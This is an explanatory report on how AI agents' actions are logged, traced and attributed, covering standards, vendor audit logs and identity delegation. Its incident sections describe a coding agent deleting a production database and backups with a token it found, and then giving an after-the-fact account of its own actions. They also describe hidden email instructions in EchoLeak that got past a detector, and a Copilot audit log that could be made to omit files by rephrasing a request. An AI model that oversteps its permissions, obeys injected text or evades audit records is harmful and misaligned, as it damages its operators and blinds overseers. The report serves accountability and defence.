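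Clause 7 lists the events that trigger a log entry. Some come from ordinary operation: software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, users' requests, the outcomes of those requests and the transmission of user information. Others come from automated monitoring, which looks for attacks, unwanted bias, inputs the system wasn't designed for, and drift, where a model's performance changes over time. The rest come from human oversight, such as an employee stepping in. In the camera refund case, most of these triggers would not fire, because the payment service accepted the instruction, €1,800 is a normal price for a camera, and a polite email about a return looks like any other. The log would contain only the shopper's request and its outcome, probably recorded as "refund issued".

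Clause 8 covers the information to log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an expert article from the German electrical engineering association, summarizes the required content. Logs must include error codes and messages, severity, impact, the context of the system, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. They must also record how the system handled the error, including the operation that failed, any retries, the fallback, whether the user was notified, and the steps to recovery. These fields would provide strong evidence if the connection to the payment service had dropped and the agent had paid twice, but most would be empty if every component had worked and the money had still gone to a stranger.

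Clause 9 covers storage and access, with separate provisions for AI users (here, the retailer), AI providers (the helpdesk company) and third parties. According to VDE, an organisation's own governance rules determine who may read, write or delete a log, and a third party gets access only if it has permission and can store the log securely and delete it when it is no longer needed. Long-term storage applies only to logs that a law or regulation requires.

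Annex A contains an information model, a sample data structure for log entries, but it is informative and therefore optional. Two vendors could both comply and still produce logs with incompatible structures, which matters when a reviewer has to combine the helpdesk company's records with the payment service's.

### How the European draft builds on it

ISO/IEC 24970 describes how an AI system can keep logs. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects this to the law, particularly Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the split is deliberate. ISO leads the technical work, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC refer to it and add an annex that maps each clause to the Act. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows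 it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a draft that CEN circulated for comment in May 2026, puts its duties on the provider of the AI system. The provider must identify the situations in which the system could cause harm and choose a level of traceability to match. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute it. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. This is useful for the refund, because an approval that never came would count as an event.

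Two other definitions limit how much the draft would help the shopper. Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those. Under the draft, interference with rights can be economic, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, so a vendor and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a lost €1,800 qualifies. For the purposes of Article 12, traceability means having enough information in the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could pass both tests while paying the wrong person, because its vendor intended it to issue refunds.

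Neither document seems to have been published as a standard yet. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in early December 2026, as did *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, DIN, in mid-November. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both documents as under development in July. The planned dates for Europe are 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

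Those dates could move in either direction. The first standard written to support the AI Act, on quality management, came out only in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for the rest, under which a draft with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the comments go into the next version. If prEN 18229-1 takes this route, comments made in 2026 about its neglect of agents may not lead to changes until a second edition.

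### Tool calls, memory and delegation

Both drafts apply to AI agents, since the Act's definition of an AI system includes them. But the examples suggest the committees were thinking of other kinds of systems. The European draft gives temperature readings, switches and processor load as examples of events, and its most specific requirements concern systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

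Tool calls are the most serious omission. None of the triggers in clause 7 of ISO/IEC 24970 is a call to an outside tool. Clause 6 lists communication between the system and its components as a possible source of information, which a vendor could read as covering the order lookup. It is less clear whether the payment service is a component or a separate system. If it is separate, the vendor's own risk assessment determines whether the call, including the account number, is logged.

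The ISO draft lists the use of stored or external data as another possible source, which could cover the agent reading a saved note about the shopper's account. But the draft's triggers don't include writing a note, so a reviewer might be unable to trace a planted account number.

Delegation comes closest to being covered, but in a different sense. The ISO draft mentions decisions that one AI system hands to another, again as something a log can include. It also defines the transfer of control from one controller to another, such as when an operator takes over a machine. This describes who is in control, but not who allowed an agent to spend the retailer's money or whether that permission still applied after one agent passed the task to another. Identity standards cover those questions.

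A vendor could comply with both drafts by logging tool calls, memory writes and delegation, or by logging none of them and documenting a plausible risk assessment. A retailer whose contract requires software to be "compliant with ISO/IEC 24970" would therefore need to name all three separately if it wants them logged.

### Run-time traces

Engineers have meanwhile built conventions of their own. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports what it is doing, and many monitoring products accept its format. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. All the spans in a run share a trace identifier. For the refund, they might look like this:

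```
invoke_agent refund-agent       14:02:03 - 14:02:14
    chat model-a                14:02:03 - 14:02:06
    execute_tool lookup_order   14:02:06 - 14:02:07
    chat model-a                14:02:07 - 14:02:10
    execute_tool issue_refund   14:02:10 - 14:02:11
    chat model-a                14:02:11 - 14:02:14
```

Each span also carries attributes, which are named values. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names so that tools from different companies can read them. `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the model that the software requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name of the model that generated the response. Recording both matters if a name such as "latest" can refer to different models. Other attributes hold the agent's name, the tool's name, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and an identifier for the conversation.

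These conventions are the only standard discussed here that treats a tool call by an AI agent as an operation with its own record. A reviewer would see from the trace that the agent looked up the order before it paid and that it issued only one refund in this run. But with default settings the trace wouldn't include the account number. The conventions classify the text of prompts and replies, the standing instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls as "opt-in", and advise software not to capture them unless the operator turns this on. This is sensible because prompts can be very long and often contain personal data. An operator who wants the content can put it in the span itself, or store it elsewhere under tighter access rules and keep only a reference in the trace.

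The retailer can't make that choice for an embedded agent, because the setting is in the vendor's software. If the vendor left it off, the trace would show that something called `issue_refund` ran for one second. The retailer would learn far less from that than from the improved security log above.

Throughout 2025, OpenTelemetry releases labelled the conventions for generative AI as "development", which means that names can still change. That year, `gen_ai.system`, the attribute for the company supplying the model, became `gen_ai.provider.name`. An auditor who searches two years of records under one name may miss those that use the other, so a vendor that keeps traces as evidence should also record which version of the conventions it used.

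Monitoring systems can also lose spans by design. To save money, operators often keep only a sample of traces. If a vendor keeps one run in ten, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't keep the camera refund. When spans arrive faster than the software can export them, OpenTelemetry's standard exporter drops the excess so that logging doesn't slow the product down. Both practices are reasonable for debugging, but for an audit trail, the vendor would have to exempt consequential actions such as payments from sampling and count the spans it drops.

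The trace can extend into another company's systems if both sides cooperate. Trace Context, a companion standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a header that carries the trace identifier with each request. The payment service can ignore this header, but if the service stores it, a reviewer can match the service's entry to the right run without guessing from times and amounts.

### Recording where the account number came from

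Decision provenance concerns which piece of data came from which. Spans don't show this directly, because they record which operation triggered which. In 2013 the W3C published PROV, a general vocabulary for describing provenance, which has three kinds of element. An entity is a thing, such as an email or a payment instruction. An activity, such as a model call, happens over time and uses or produces entities. A PROV agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, so the term covers the retailer and its staff as well as the AI agent.

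Named relations connect these elements. In a simplified form of PROV's notation, part of the refund would look like this:

```
used(model_call_2, march_message)
used(model_call_2, order_record)
wasGeneratedBy(refund_instruction, model_call_2)
wasDerivedFrom(refund_instruction, march_message)
wasAssociatedWith(model_call_2, refund_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(refund_agent, retailer)
```

A reviewer could start from the refund instruction and follow these lines back to the message from March. The last line also records delegation, which the AI logging drafts have no place for. But it records only a claim that the agent acted for the retailer, and can't prove that the retailer agreed.

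The fourth line needs more care than the others because the vendor's software can't observe that the account number in the instruction came from the March message. It can record with certainty that the message and the order record were both in the model's input, and that the model produced the instruction. PROV doesn't allow anyone to infer that an output derives from an input merely because one activity used the input and generated the output. Software could add the link by searching the inputs for the number 4471, which would work well if the number appears in only one place. For a decision such as whether the shopper deserved a refund, there is no string to search for, so someone would have to test an input's influence by removing it and running the agent again.

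*PROV-AGENT*, by Souza and colleagues (2025), extends the PROV vocabulary to AI agents. It adds prompts, responses and models as entities, and model calls and tool uses as activities, so a reviewer can query an agent's steps together with the rest of a workflow. With PROV alone, each company would have to invent its own names for these entities and activities. Souza and colleagues built it for scientific computing, where an agent's output may feed simulations or control equipment, and an early error can spread through every later step. They capture the information by adding markers to the code of the agent and its tools.

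That method suits a laboratory that controls its own code. The retailer can't add markers to the helpdesk company's software, nor can the helpdesk company add them to the payment service's. Each company could still export its part of the record in PROV-AGENT's format if they all agreed on identifiers for the things they share, such as the payment instruction. PROV-AGENT is a research proposal that vendors have no obligation to support.

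### Evidence of how software was built

Component provenance has stronger standards, because attackers have repeatedly slipped malicious code into software on its way to customers. One of these standards, in-toto, defines a signed statement, or attestation, about a piece of software. Each attestation identifies the software by its hash, or fingerprint, and makes a claim about it, such as that it passed certain tests. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash to check that the attestation refers to that exact file.

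SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies a record of how a build system produced a program, from which source code and with which inputs. Its build track has three levels above zero. At Level 1, the record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it, which makes it harder to forge. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the people whose code it is building, so a developer would have trouble hiding a change from the record. Companies can also publish signed records, or attestations, in a transparency log, a shared register that makes later changes detectable.

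A bill of materials is an inventory of the components inside a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have added fields for AI, so that a supplier can list its models and datasets with their versions, licences and origins. A retailer could then quickly check whether its helpdesk product contains a model recently reported as faulty. However, the inventory is the supplier's own declaration, so its reliability depends on the supplier's records.

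If the helpdesk company does all of this perfectly, the retailer receives a full list of components and proof that build 5.12 of the agent software came from reviewed source code on a secure build service. None of this information is about the camera. The same build handled thousands of refunds that day, most of them presumably correct, and every one has the same attestation. The retailer can use this evidence to rule out sabotage of the program after review, which is useful, but not to distinguish a fraudulent email from a vague refund policy, because both arrived after the build had finished.

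The helpdesk company also cannot identify most of its language models by hash, because computing a hash requires the file. It reaches these models over the internet and never receives their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Its inventory identifies each of them only by a name that someone else supplied.

### Changes that neither kind of record shows

Standards for decision provenance cover the fact that an agent used a prompt, a model and a tool, while standards for component provenance cover what each of these consisted of. If the two sets of records aren't linked when the agent runs, a vendor could change a component between two refunds the agent issues, and both sets would look complete without showing which version was used for each refund.

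A vendor may move traffic between models during the day, as Zendesk does, and a model provider may put a new model behind an old name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The comparison was possible because the provider offered both versions under dated names. A retailer that sees only the name of the helpdesk product cannot make such a comparison.

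Prompts change even more easily. Vendors often keep them in a database or a settings service so staff can edit them without releasing new software. Suppose an employee of the helpdesk company adds a line at 13:40 telling the agent to reuse payment details from earlier in the conversation. This edit causes the wrong payment, but it doesn't appear in any of the records. The program is still build 5.12, its attestation is still valid, its bill of materials is unchanged, and every trace still shows `refund-agent` calling `model-a`.

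Tool descriptions get the least attention. An agent learns what a tool does from a short text in the model's input, written by the tool provider. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, an agent's software can fetch the list of tools and their descriptions from the provider's server. The server can announce that the list has changed, but the announcement doesn't include what changed. If the payment service shortened "account number from the original payment" to "account number", the model might start looking for one in the thread. Security researchers have warned that a malicious provider could wait until a customer has approved a harmless tool and then rewrite its description.

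The European logging draft partly addresses this with a subclause on events that may indicate a "substantial modification" of the AI system. The definition of that term excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned for in its initial conformity assessment, unless they alter the system's purpose. A vendor that always intended to switch among models could argue that no single switch qualifies, and a one-line prompt edit seems even less likely to qualify.

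A workable remedy is to record the fingerprints as part of each run. When the refund starts, the vendor's software would store hashes of the standing prompt and the tool descriptions, the build identifier, and the exact model name returned with each reply. A reviewer could then verify the build with in-toto and SLSA, check a stored copy of the prompt against its hash, and use PROV to link both to the payment. This would show that the prompt had changed at 13:40. The vendor could also give the retailer the fingerprints without revealing the prompt. The model would remain the weak point because it can change while its name stays the same, and only the model provider can tell when that happens.

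### The standards against the reviewer's questions

The table shows how much each standard would help answer the six questions about the refund if a vendor does only what the standard requires or sets as the default.

| Standard | What did it see? | What did it do? | On whose authority? | Which versions? | Why? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 logging controls | No, unless the organisation chooses to log model calls | Yes, for each type of event chosen | The login; at higher impact levels, added details such as the rule | No | No | An alert when logging fails |
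| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Inputs, depending on risk | The request and its outcome; tool calls not named | Human interventions; delegation not named | Component identifiers | No | Monitoring of the logging component |
| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Changes in inputs, depending on risk | Events relevant to risk | Not for a refund agent | Signs of substantial modification | No | An expected event that did not occur counts as an event |
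| OpenTelemetry for generative AI | No; opt-in | Name and time of each tool call; arguments are opt-in | The agent's name | Model name | No; any captured text is opt-in | Broken links within a trace, but not a lost trace |
| W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT | Yes, if each company records it | Yes, if each company records it | A claimed chain of delegation | The model, as an entity | Claimed links between data | No |
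| SLSA and in-toto | No | No | No | Code, with strong proof | No | No |
| AI bill of materials | No | No | No | Declared models, datasets and code | No | No |

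## What vendor platforms log today and where the logs have failed

The standards leave many fields optional, so what a reviewer can learn about an embedded agent depends heavily on the product. Microsoft and Salesforce publish what their platforms record. On either platform, the €1,800 refund would probably leave a fuller trail than the log line naming `svc-helpdesk`, but the trail would be spread over several places, and parts of it would exist only if the retailer had changed a setting or bought a licence beforehand.

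### Microsoft

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Each time someone uses it, the software adds an entry to the organisation's audit log. According to Microsoft's guide, each entry records the user, the time, the application, the agent's name and version, and the model's name, version and provider. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot opened, what it did with each one, and whether it succeeded. One flag shows whether Microsoft's detectors found an attempt to talk Copilot out of its rules, and another shows whether they found instructions hidden in something it read.

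The entry contains an identifier for each prompt and reply, but not their text. The text is in the user's mailbox, and Microsoft says an administrator can retrieve it with eDiscovery, a tool for collecting evidence in legal cases. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that a separate tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. A reviewer therefore has to combine data from two stores, which may have different retention periods.

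Copilot auditing costs nothing extra and is on wherever ordinary auditing is on, but CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), written for firms that manage other companies' IT, says most of them never look at the entries. Microsoft keeps the entries for 180 days by default and lets administrators export search results as a spreadsheet file. The premium audit service keeps records of email, file storage and sign-ins for a year, but records of all other activities for 180 days. Copilot entries seem to be in the second group, so a customer who wants to keep them longer would need to set its own retention policy.

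Microsoft covers agents that work under their own accounts with a separate product, Agent 365, which became generally available to businesses on 1 May 2026. It automatically audits each agent, including its tool calls and messages to other agents, but eDiscovery covers only conversations between agents and people. If one agent sorted a shopper's email and passed it to another, a reviewer could see that the two agents had been in contact but couldn't use eDiscovery to export what the first one wrote.

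Agent 365 also collects traces based on OpenTelemetry. Microsoft's *Agent observability*, written while the product was in preview, lists the attributes that a developer must supply before publishing an agent in Microsoft's store. The arguments of each tool call are required, so the trace would include the account ending in 4471. This is stricter than OpenTelemetry's conventions, which make arguments opt-in. Reasoning traces are optional, and the results of tool calls aren't on the list. If the wrong number came from the order lookup, the reviewer would need the developer to have recorded the next model input in full.

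Microsoft lets the developer of an outside vendor's agent decide what trace data to send. The retailer could therefore buy Agent 365, connect the helpdesk agent to it, and still see only the fields the helpdesk company chose to send. Microsoft also deletes the traces after 30 days and stores nothing from before the customer's licence or trial began.

Microsoft's licensing FAQ lists Agent 365 at $15 per user per month, or $99 as part of a larger bundle. Enterprise customers who buy it separately must already have Microsoft 365 E5 or an equivalent pair of security products. The FAQ lists audit logs for agent activity both as a feature of any Microsoft cloud subscription and as a feature that requires an Agent 365 licence, so a retailer would want to clarify which applies before an incident.

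### Salesforce

The audit trail in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building and running agents, starts only when an administrator turns on data collection. Salesforce's *Close the Agentforce Usage Visibility Gap With the AI Usage Data Model* warns that the platform doesn't fill in earlier events. The trail then includes the text of each prompt, a copy with personal details masked, data about the user and a safety score, according to Salesforce's *Enable Trusted Agents with Data 360*.

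Session tracing also records the agent's own steps. Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* describes a trace that splits each session into turns and records the user's words, the agent's planning decisions, the model's inputs and outputs, any errors and the final reply. If the agent hands work to a second agent, the trace follows that work.

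Another setting, off by default, records the software behind each action. *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026) describes an agent that tried to look up an account. The workflow finished with the status "OK", but the action that called it failed. The explanation was in one attribute, which showed that the database search had matched no rows. The step's name was also misleading, because it suggested that the software was creating a record when it was only searching for one.

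Every step in Scott's traces has the status "OK" or "ERROR", which helps engineers find faults. In the refund run, every step would presumably be "OK", because the payment service did what the agent asked. A reviewer would have to read the model's output to find the account number, then search the earlier inputs for its source.

Salesforce no longer charges for the data that its standard monitoring uses, though customers who build new dashboards still pay. Staff can select sessions and download them by hand. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface for automatic collection that returns one session per request, and only if the session began within the previous 72 hours. Staff can still search older sessions inside Salesforce while the data remains there. Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025) sets no retention period and refers customers to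 the retention rules of the underlying service.

| | Copilot audit log | Agent 365 | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Identifiers only; text in the user's mailbox | Compulsory for agents in Microsoft's store | Yes, once collection is on |
| Tool calls | Name and version of each plugin | Name and arguments; results not on the list | Agent's actions; a second setting adds the software behind them |
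| Files and data used | Each resource opened | Files stored in Microsoft 365 | Retrieved passages, linked to their source |
| Agent identity | Identifier, name and version | The agent's own account, and who called it | Session, user and any subagents |
| On by default | Yes, where auditing is on | With a licence, for agents built with Microsoft's tools | Audit trail and back-end tracing are not |
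| Cost | Included | $15 per user per month, or in a bundle | Standard monitoring included |
| Kept for | 180 days | 30 days for traces | Depends on the underlying service |
| Export | Spreadsheet file | eDiscovery, for conversations with people | Manual download; automated export within 72 hours |

The shortest of these periods could easily run out before anyone complains, since a shopper might reasonably wait a week for her money before asking where it was. Suppose the agent paid the wrong account on Monday 14 September 2026. On Agentforce, the automated export would stop returning that session on Thursday. Agent 365 would delete its trace in mid-October, while an entry in the Copilot audit log would last until March 2027.

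### What the model provider keeps

A model provider could in principle supply a second copy of what the agent saw. In 2025, OpenAI kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. Anthropic deleted API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions such as content that broke its rules, which it could keep for up to two years. Google kept prompts sent to its Gemini API for 55 days. Providers revise these terms, so an investigator needs the terms that applied on the day the agent ran.

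Large vendors often negotiate zero data retention, under which the model provider discards the content of a request after processing it. Salesforce has such a policy for all the outside models behind Agentforce. The provider may still have billing data, such as the time of a call and the number of tokens, which could confirm that a call took place but not which account number the prompt contained.

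Data retention terms also limit what a court can obtain. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had none of their data to preserve.

Sometimes the developer of the model never receives the data. Salesforce said in 2025 that it used Anthropic's models on Amazon's servers and some of OpenAI's on Microsoft's, so the prompts went to the hosting company. It told customers to ask their account executive which model their agents used, although its own log of model requests has a field for the model's name. Customers may also bring a model under their own contract with a provider, in which case Salesforce's retention policy doesn't apply. This may be the most practical way for a retailer to get an outside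 copy of its prompts, but it creates another store of shoppers' data to protect.

### Files missing from Copilot's audit log

Copilot's audit log was incomplete for part of 2025. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the log when he happened to notice that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the log. He then found that he could cause the omission deliberately with a simple change to the request. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents without leaving the usual log entry.

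Korman describes what followed in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, while Microsoft still listed his report as one it was trying to reproduce. Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August and rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". It didn't issue a CVE, the public identifier companies use to track security flaws, and on 14 August it told Korman that it didn't plan to notify customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

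The fix seems to have worked, based on a single test by an independent writer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated a request of this kind a few days later and found the files listed.

Repairing the log doesn't restore the missing entries. If an entry from June 2025 lists no file, a customer can't tell whether Copilot opened none or the log omitted one. There is no obvious second record to check, either. Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file, the log by design shows a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access. He thinks this is correct, since the user didn't open the file directly, but it made a single entry the main evidence of each reading. Under the default 180-day retention, the last affected entries expired in February 2026, so most customers can no longer look for gaps.

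Microsoft's silence about the bug seems harder to defend than the bug itself. Hospitals and other regulated organisations use these logs to show who has seen sensitive data, and a customer who doesn't know a log was incomplete may present it as complete.

### Intruders using a chat agent's credentials

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies can connect it to other systems, including Salesforce, through tokens, which let one program use another without a password. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce databases, then searched it for passwords and access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google's threat intelligence team published an account on 26 August and later said that more than 700 organisations were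 potentially affected.

The intruders didn't have to trick the language model. Their requests appeared to come from an integration that each customer had approved, so Salesforce's logs attributed them to Drift. As with `svc-helpdesk`, the login alone didn't show who was using it. Investigators distinguished the intruders from the real Drift by other fields, mainly the source network address of each request and the name of the software that sent it.

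The intruders tried to hide the theft by deleting the query jobs they had run, but Google's team reported that this didn't affect the event logs. Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, used the remaining logs to reconstruct the 17 August export of its support cases, which took just over three minutes. These boundary records were good evidence, but they weren't equally available to all customers, because Salesforce sells the more detailed event logs as part of an add-on monitoring product.

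Salesforce's logs couldn't show how the tokens had leaked. Salesloft's investigators traced the leak to Salesloft's own systems. Intruders had been inside the GitHub account, where the company stored source code, between March and June. To follow the whole attack, a customer would have needed records from both companies, and Salesloft had missed the intrusion for months.

### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues use the Copilot flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) to illustrate what an investigator would need. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and they could take effect when Copilot read the email while answering a related question, without the recipient clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025 and published it that June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, so there is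 no known real attack to judge the logs by.

After a similar attack, an entry in Microsoft's current audit log should list the attacker's email among the resources Copilot opened, along with any private files. The flag for hidden instructions would be little help, because it records only what the detector notices, and the researchers had got past the detector. The leaked data would be in the text of Copilot's reply, which the entry doesn't include. A reviewer who already suspected the email could find the entry and retrieve the reply from the mailbox, but one who searched only for flagged entries would miss it.

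Finding the email also wouldn't be enough to decide what to repair. The audit entry is evidence only of the hostile text, but Ezell and colleagues point out that weak input filtering, or access to more tools than the task requires, can contribute to a successful injection.

### A deleted production database

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that sells software to car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud host. The outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware dates the founder Jeremy Crane's post about the loss to 25 April, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes him as saying that it happened "yesterday afternoon", which would put the deletion on 24 April.

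Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's interface required no confirmation, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the agent's token had permissions broad enough for a task in a test environment to reach production. The data was eventually recovered.

The evidence for what happened is fairly strong because a missing database is hard to dispute, but the evidence for why it happened is much weaker. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026) reports that the agent encountered mismatched credentials, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, and used a token it had found. It also cautions that some of these details came from the agent itself. The experiments by Hao and colleagues give reason to doubt such after-the-fact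 explanations.

A trace made during the run would be better evidence. It would show which file the agent read the token from, and its record of earlier tool calls would show whether the agent checked which environment it was in before the deletion. Railway's record of the call could confirm the time and the token, but not whether a person or an agent was using it. If PocketOS had stored the trace on the deleted volume, the trace would have been lost too.

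### How far these cases generalise

Of these four cases, only Copilot is clearly a logging failure. Customers could work out what they had lost in the Drift attack largely because of the event logs. EchoLeak has no known victims, and the PocketOS agent was a developer's tool whose published story is more about permissions than records. These four cases don't show that most platforms' logs are unreliable.

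These cases can't be used to estimate how many log entries other products lose. Korman found the missing entries by accident, and a vendor that quietly fixes such a gap leaves no public incident to count. Logs that work as intended rarely get articles either. A single confirmed gap does disprove the claim that a log has always listed every file.

The AI Agent Index, a survey of products by Staufer and colleagues, has a much broader sample, but it relies on what companies disclose and doesn't test whether each log is complete. Documentation can correctly describe how logging is designed to work even when the logs have gaps. In July 2025, such a survey could have credited Copilot with recording every file it opened, even though some were missing from its logs.

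A retailer can partly measure for itself how often a vendor's log misses an agent's actions. It could have the agent issue 300 small refunds to accounts the retailer controls, then check that each one appears in the log with the right account number. If all 300 do, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 1% of such refunds (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The wording of the requests would have to vary, because the gap in Copilot's log depended on how the user phrased the question. The log might record all the refunds requested by 300 copies of the same email but miss some requested in other words.

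## Identifying the agent and tracing its authority across companies

The retailer's original log line records the refund but not who issued it, because it names only the shared login `svc-helpdesk`. An agent that uses an employee's login leaves a more misleading record, because the log then names a person who didn't take the action. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common standard for signing in to websites, compares this practice to giving someone else your password. Its members reported seeing the practice at private equity firms, where AI assistants sign in to email and document stores. If such an agent misbehaves or follows instructions hidden in an email, investigators can't tell from the login whether the employee or the agent was responsible.

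Other fields sometimes help, as the network address did in the Drift thefts. But an agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her account shares her network address. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The post describes consumers' agents as a harder case, because a shop doesn't control a shopper's agent and may mistake it for the shopper.

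### What an identifier should refer to

An agent's identifier could refer to a product, a version, one customer's copy or a single run. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. The paper compares this to aviation, where an investigator may need information about a particular Boeing 747 and about 747s in general. Each ID would lead to information about the system, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down.

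In the refund case, the payment service could use the product's name to work out which company to call. The retailer could use the version to find other refunds made after the prompt edit at 13:40. An identifier for the retailer's copy would distinguish the retailer's refunds from those of the vendor's other customers, but only a run identifier would distinguish the camera refund from the next one. The run identifier is the most useful of the four if the vendor stores the other three with it, because the vendor can then use it to look them up.

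The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity bound to claims that others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would check the identity and the claims each time the agent did something critical. The helpdesk company could provide such a signature for its own code but not for a hosted model whose weights it never receives. It would also have to add the prompt to the claims, or the edit at 13:40 would leave the agent's identity unchanged.

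Identifiers also don't cover agents that nobody registered. An agent can start other agents to do part of its work, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had done so. If the refund agent started a helper under its own identity, the helper's actions would look like the refund agent's.

### How authority passes to an agent

To find out who authorised the refund, a reviewer has to trace the permission from a person to the agent. OAuth is a standard for issuing tokens that show what the program holding them may do. Its Token Exchange extension, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that also names the program itself.

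Suppose that a manager at the retailer, `manager-17`, is responsible for refunds. The helpdesk platform uses two agents: a triage agent that sorts the email and a refund agent. Suppose also that the payment service accepts tokens from the retailer's authorisation server, the system that checks identities and issues tokens. Authority then passes to the refund agent in four steps:

1. The manager signs in and allows the platform to handle refunds. The server issues a token that names her as the subject, the party on whose behalf someone else will act.
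2. The triage agent sends this token to the server, together with a second token that proves its own identity. The triage agent is the actor in this exchange.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new one. The manager is still the subject, and an `act` claim names the triage agent. The server can also narrow the scope, which is the list of permitted operations, and make the token expire within minutes.
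4. The triage agent passes the task to the refund agent, which makes another exchange. The resulting token names the refund agent as the current actor and the triage agent as the previous one.

The main contents of the final token would look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.retailer.example",
  "sub": "manager-17",
  "aud": "payments.example",
  "scope": "refund.create",
  "exp": 1789387623,
  "act": {
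    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  }
}
```

`iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service that may accept it, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 14:07:03 on 14 September 2026. A payment service that stores these fields can show that the refund agent acted for the manager and received the task from the triage agent. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the manager. The payment service then can't distinguish her from the agent, as with a borrowed login.

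The standard leaves much to the server's operator, including whether to issue a token as broad as the original. When authorizing a request, the payment service must ignore every actor except the current one, so the earlier names serve only as history. That history depends on the operator's honesty, because the agents don't sign their own entries.

A scope such as `refund.create` also contains no amount or account number. NIST's August post points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can express finer permissions, and to Transaction Tokens, a draft specification for passing the details of an authorisation through a chain of calls so that authority narrows along the chain.

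When an agent responds to email, the manager may be at lunch when the shopper's message arrives at 14:02, so the platform has to rely on a permission that somebody stored earlier. The token's subject may be the employee who connected the two systems, and she may have since left the company.

Many services give the vendor an API key, a fixed password for a program, instead of a token of this kind. The key doesn't identify a subject or an actor, so the chain ends there and the payment service can again identify the caller only as `svc-helpdesk`.

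### Proving which program is calling

Token exchange only works if the refund agent can prove its identity. If its proof is a fixed key in a settings file, anyone who copies the file can impersonate the agent, much as the intruders did with the stolen Drift tokens.

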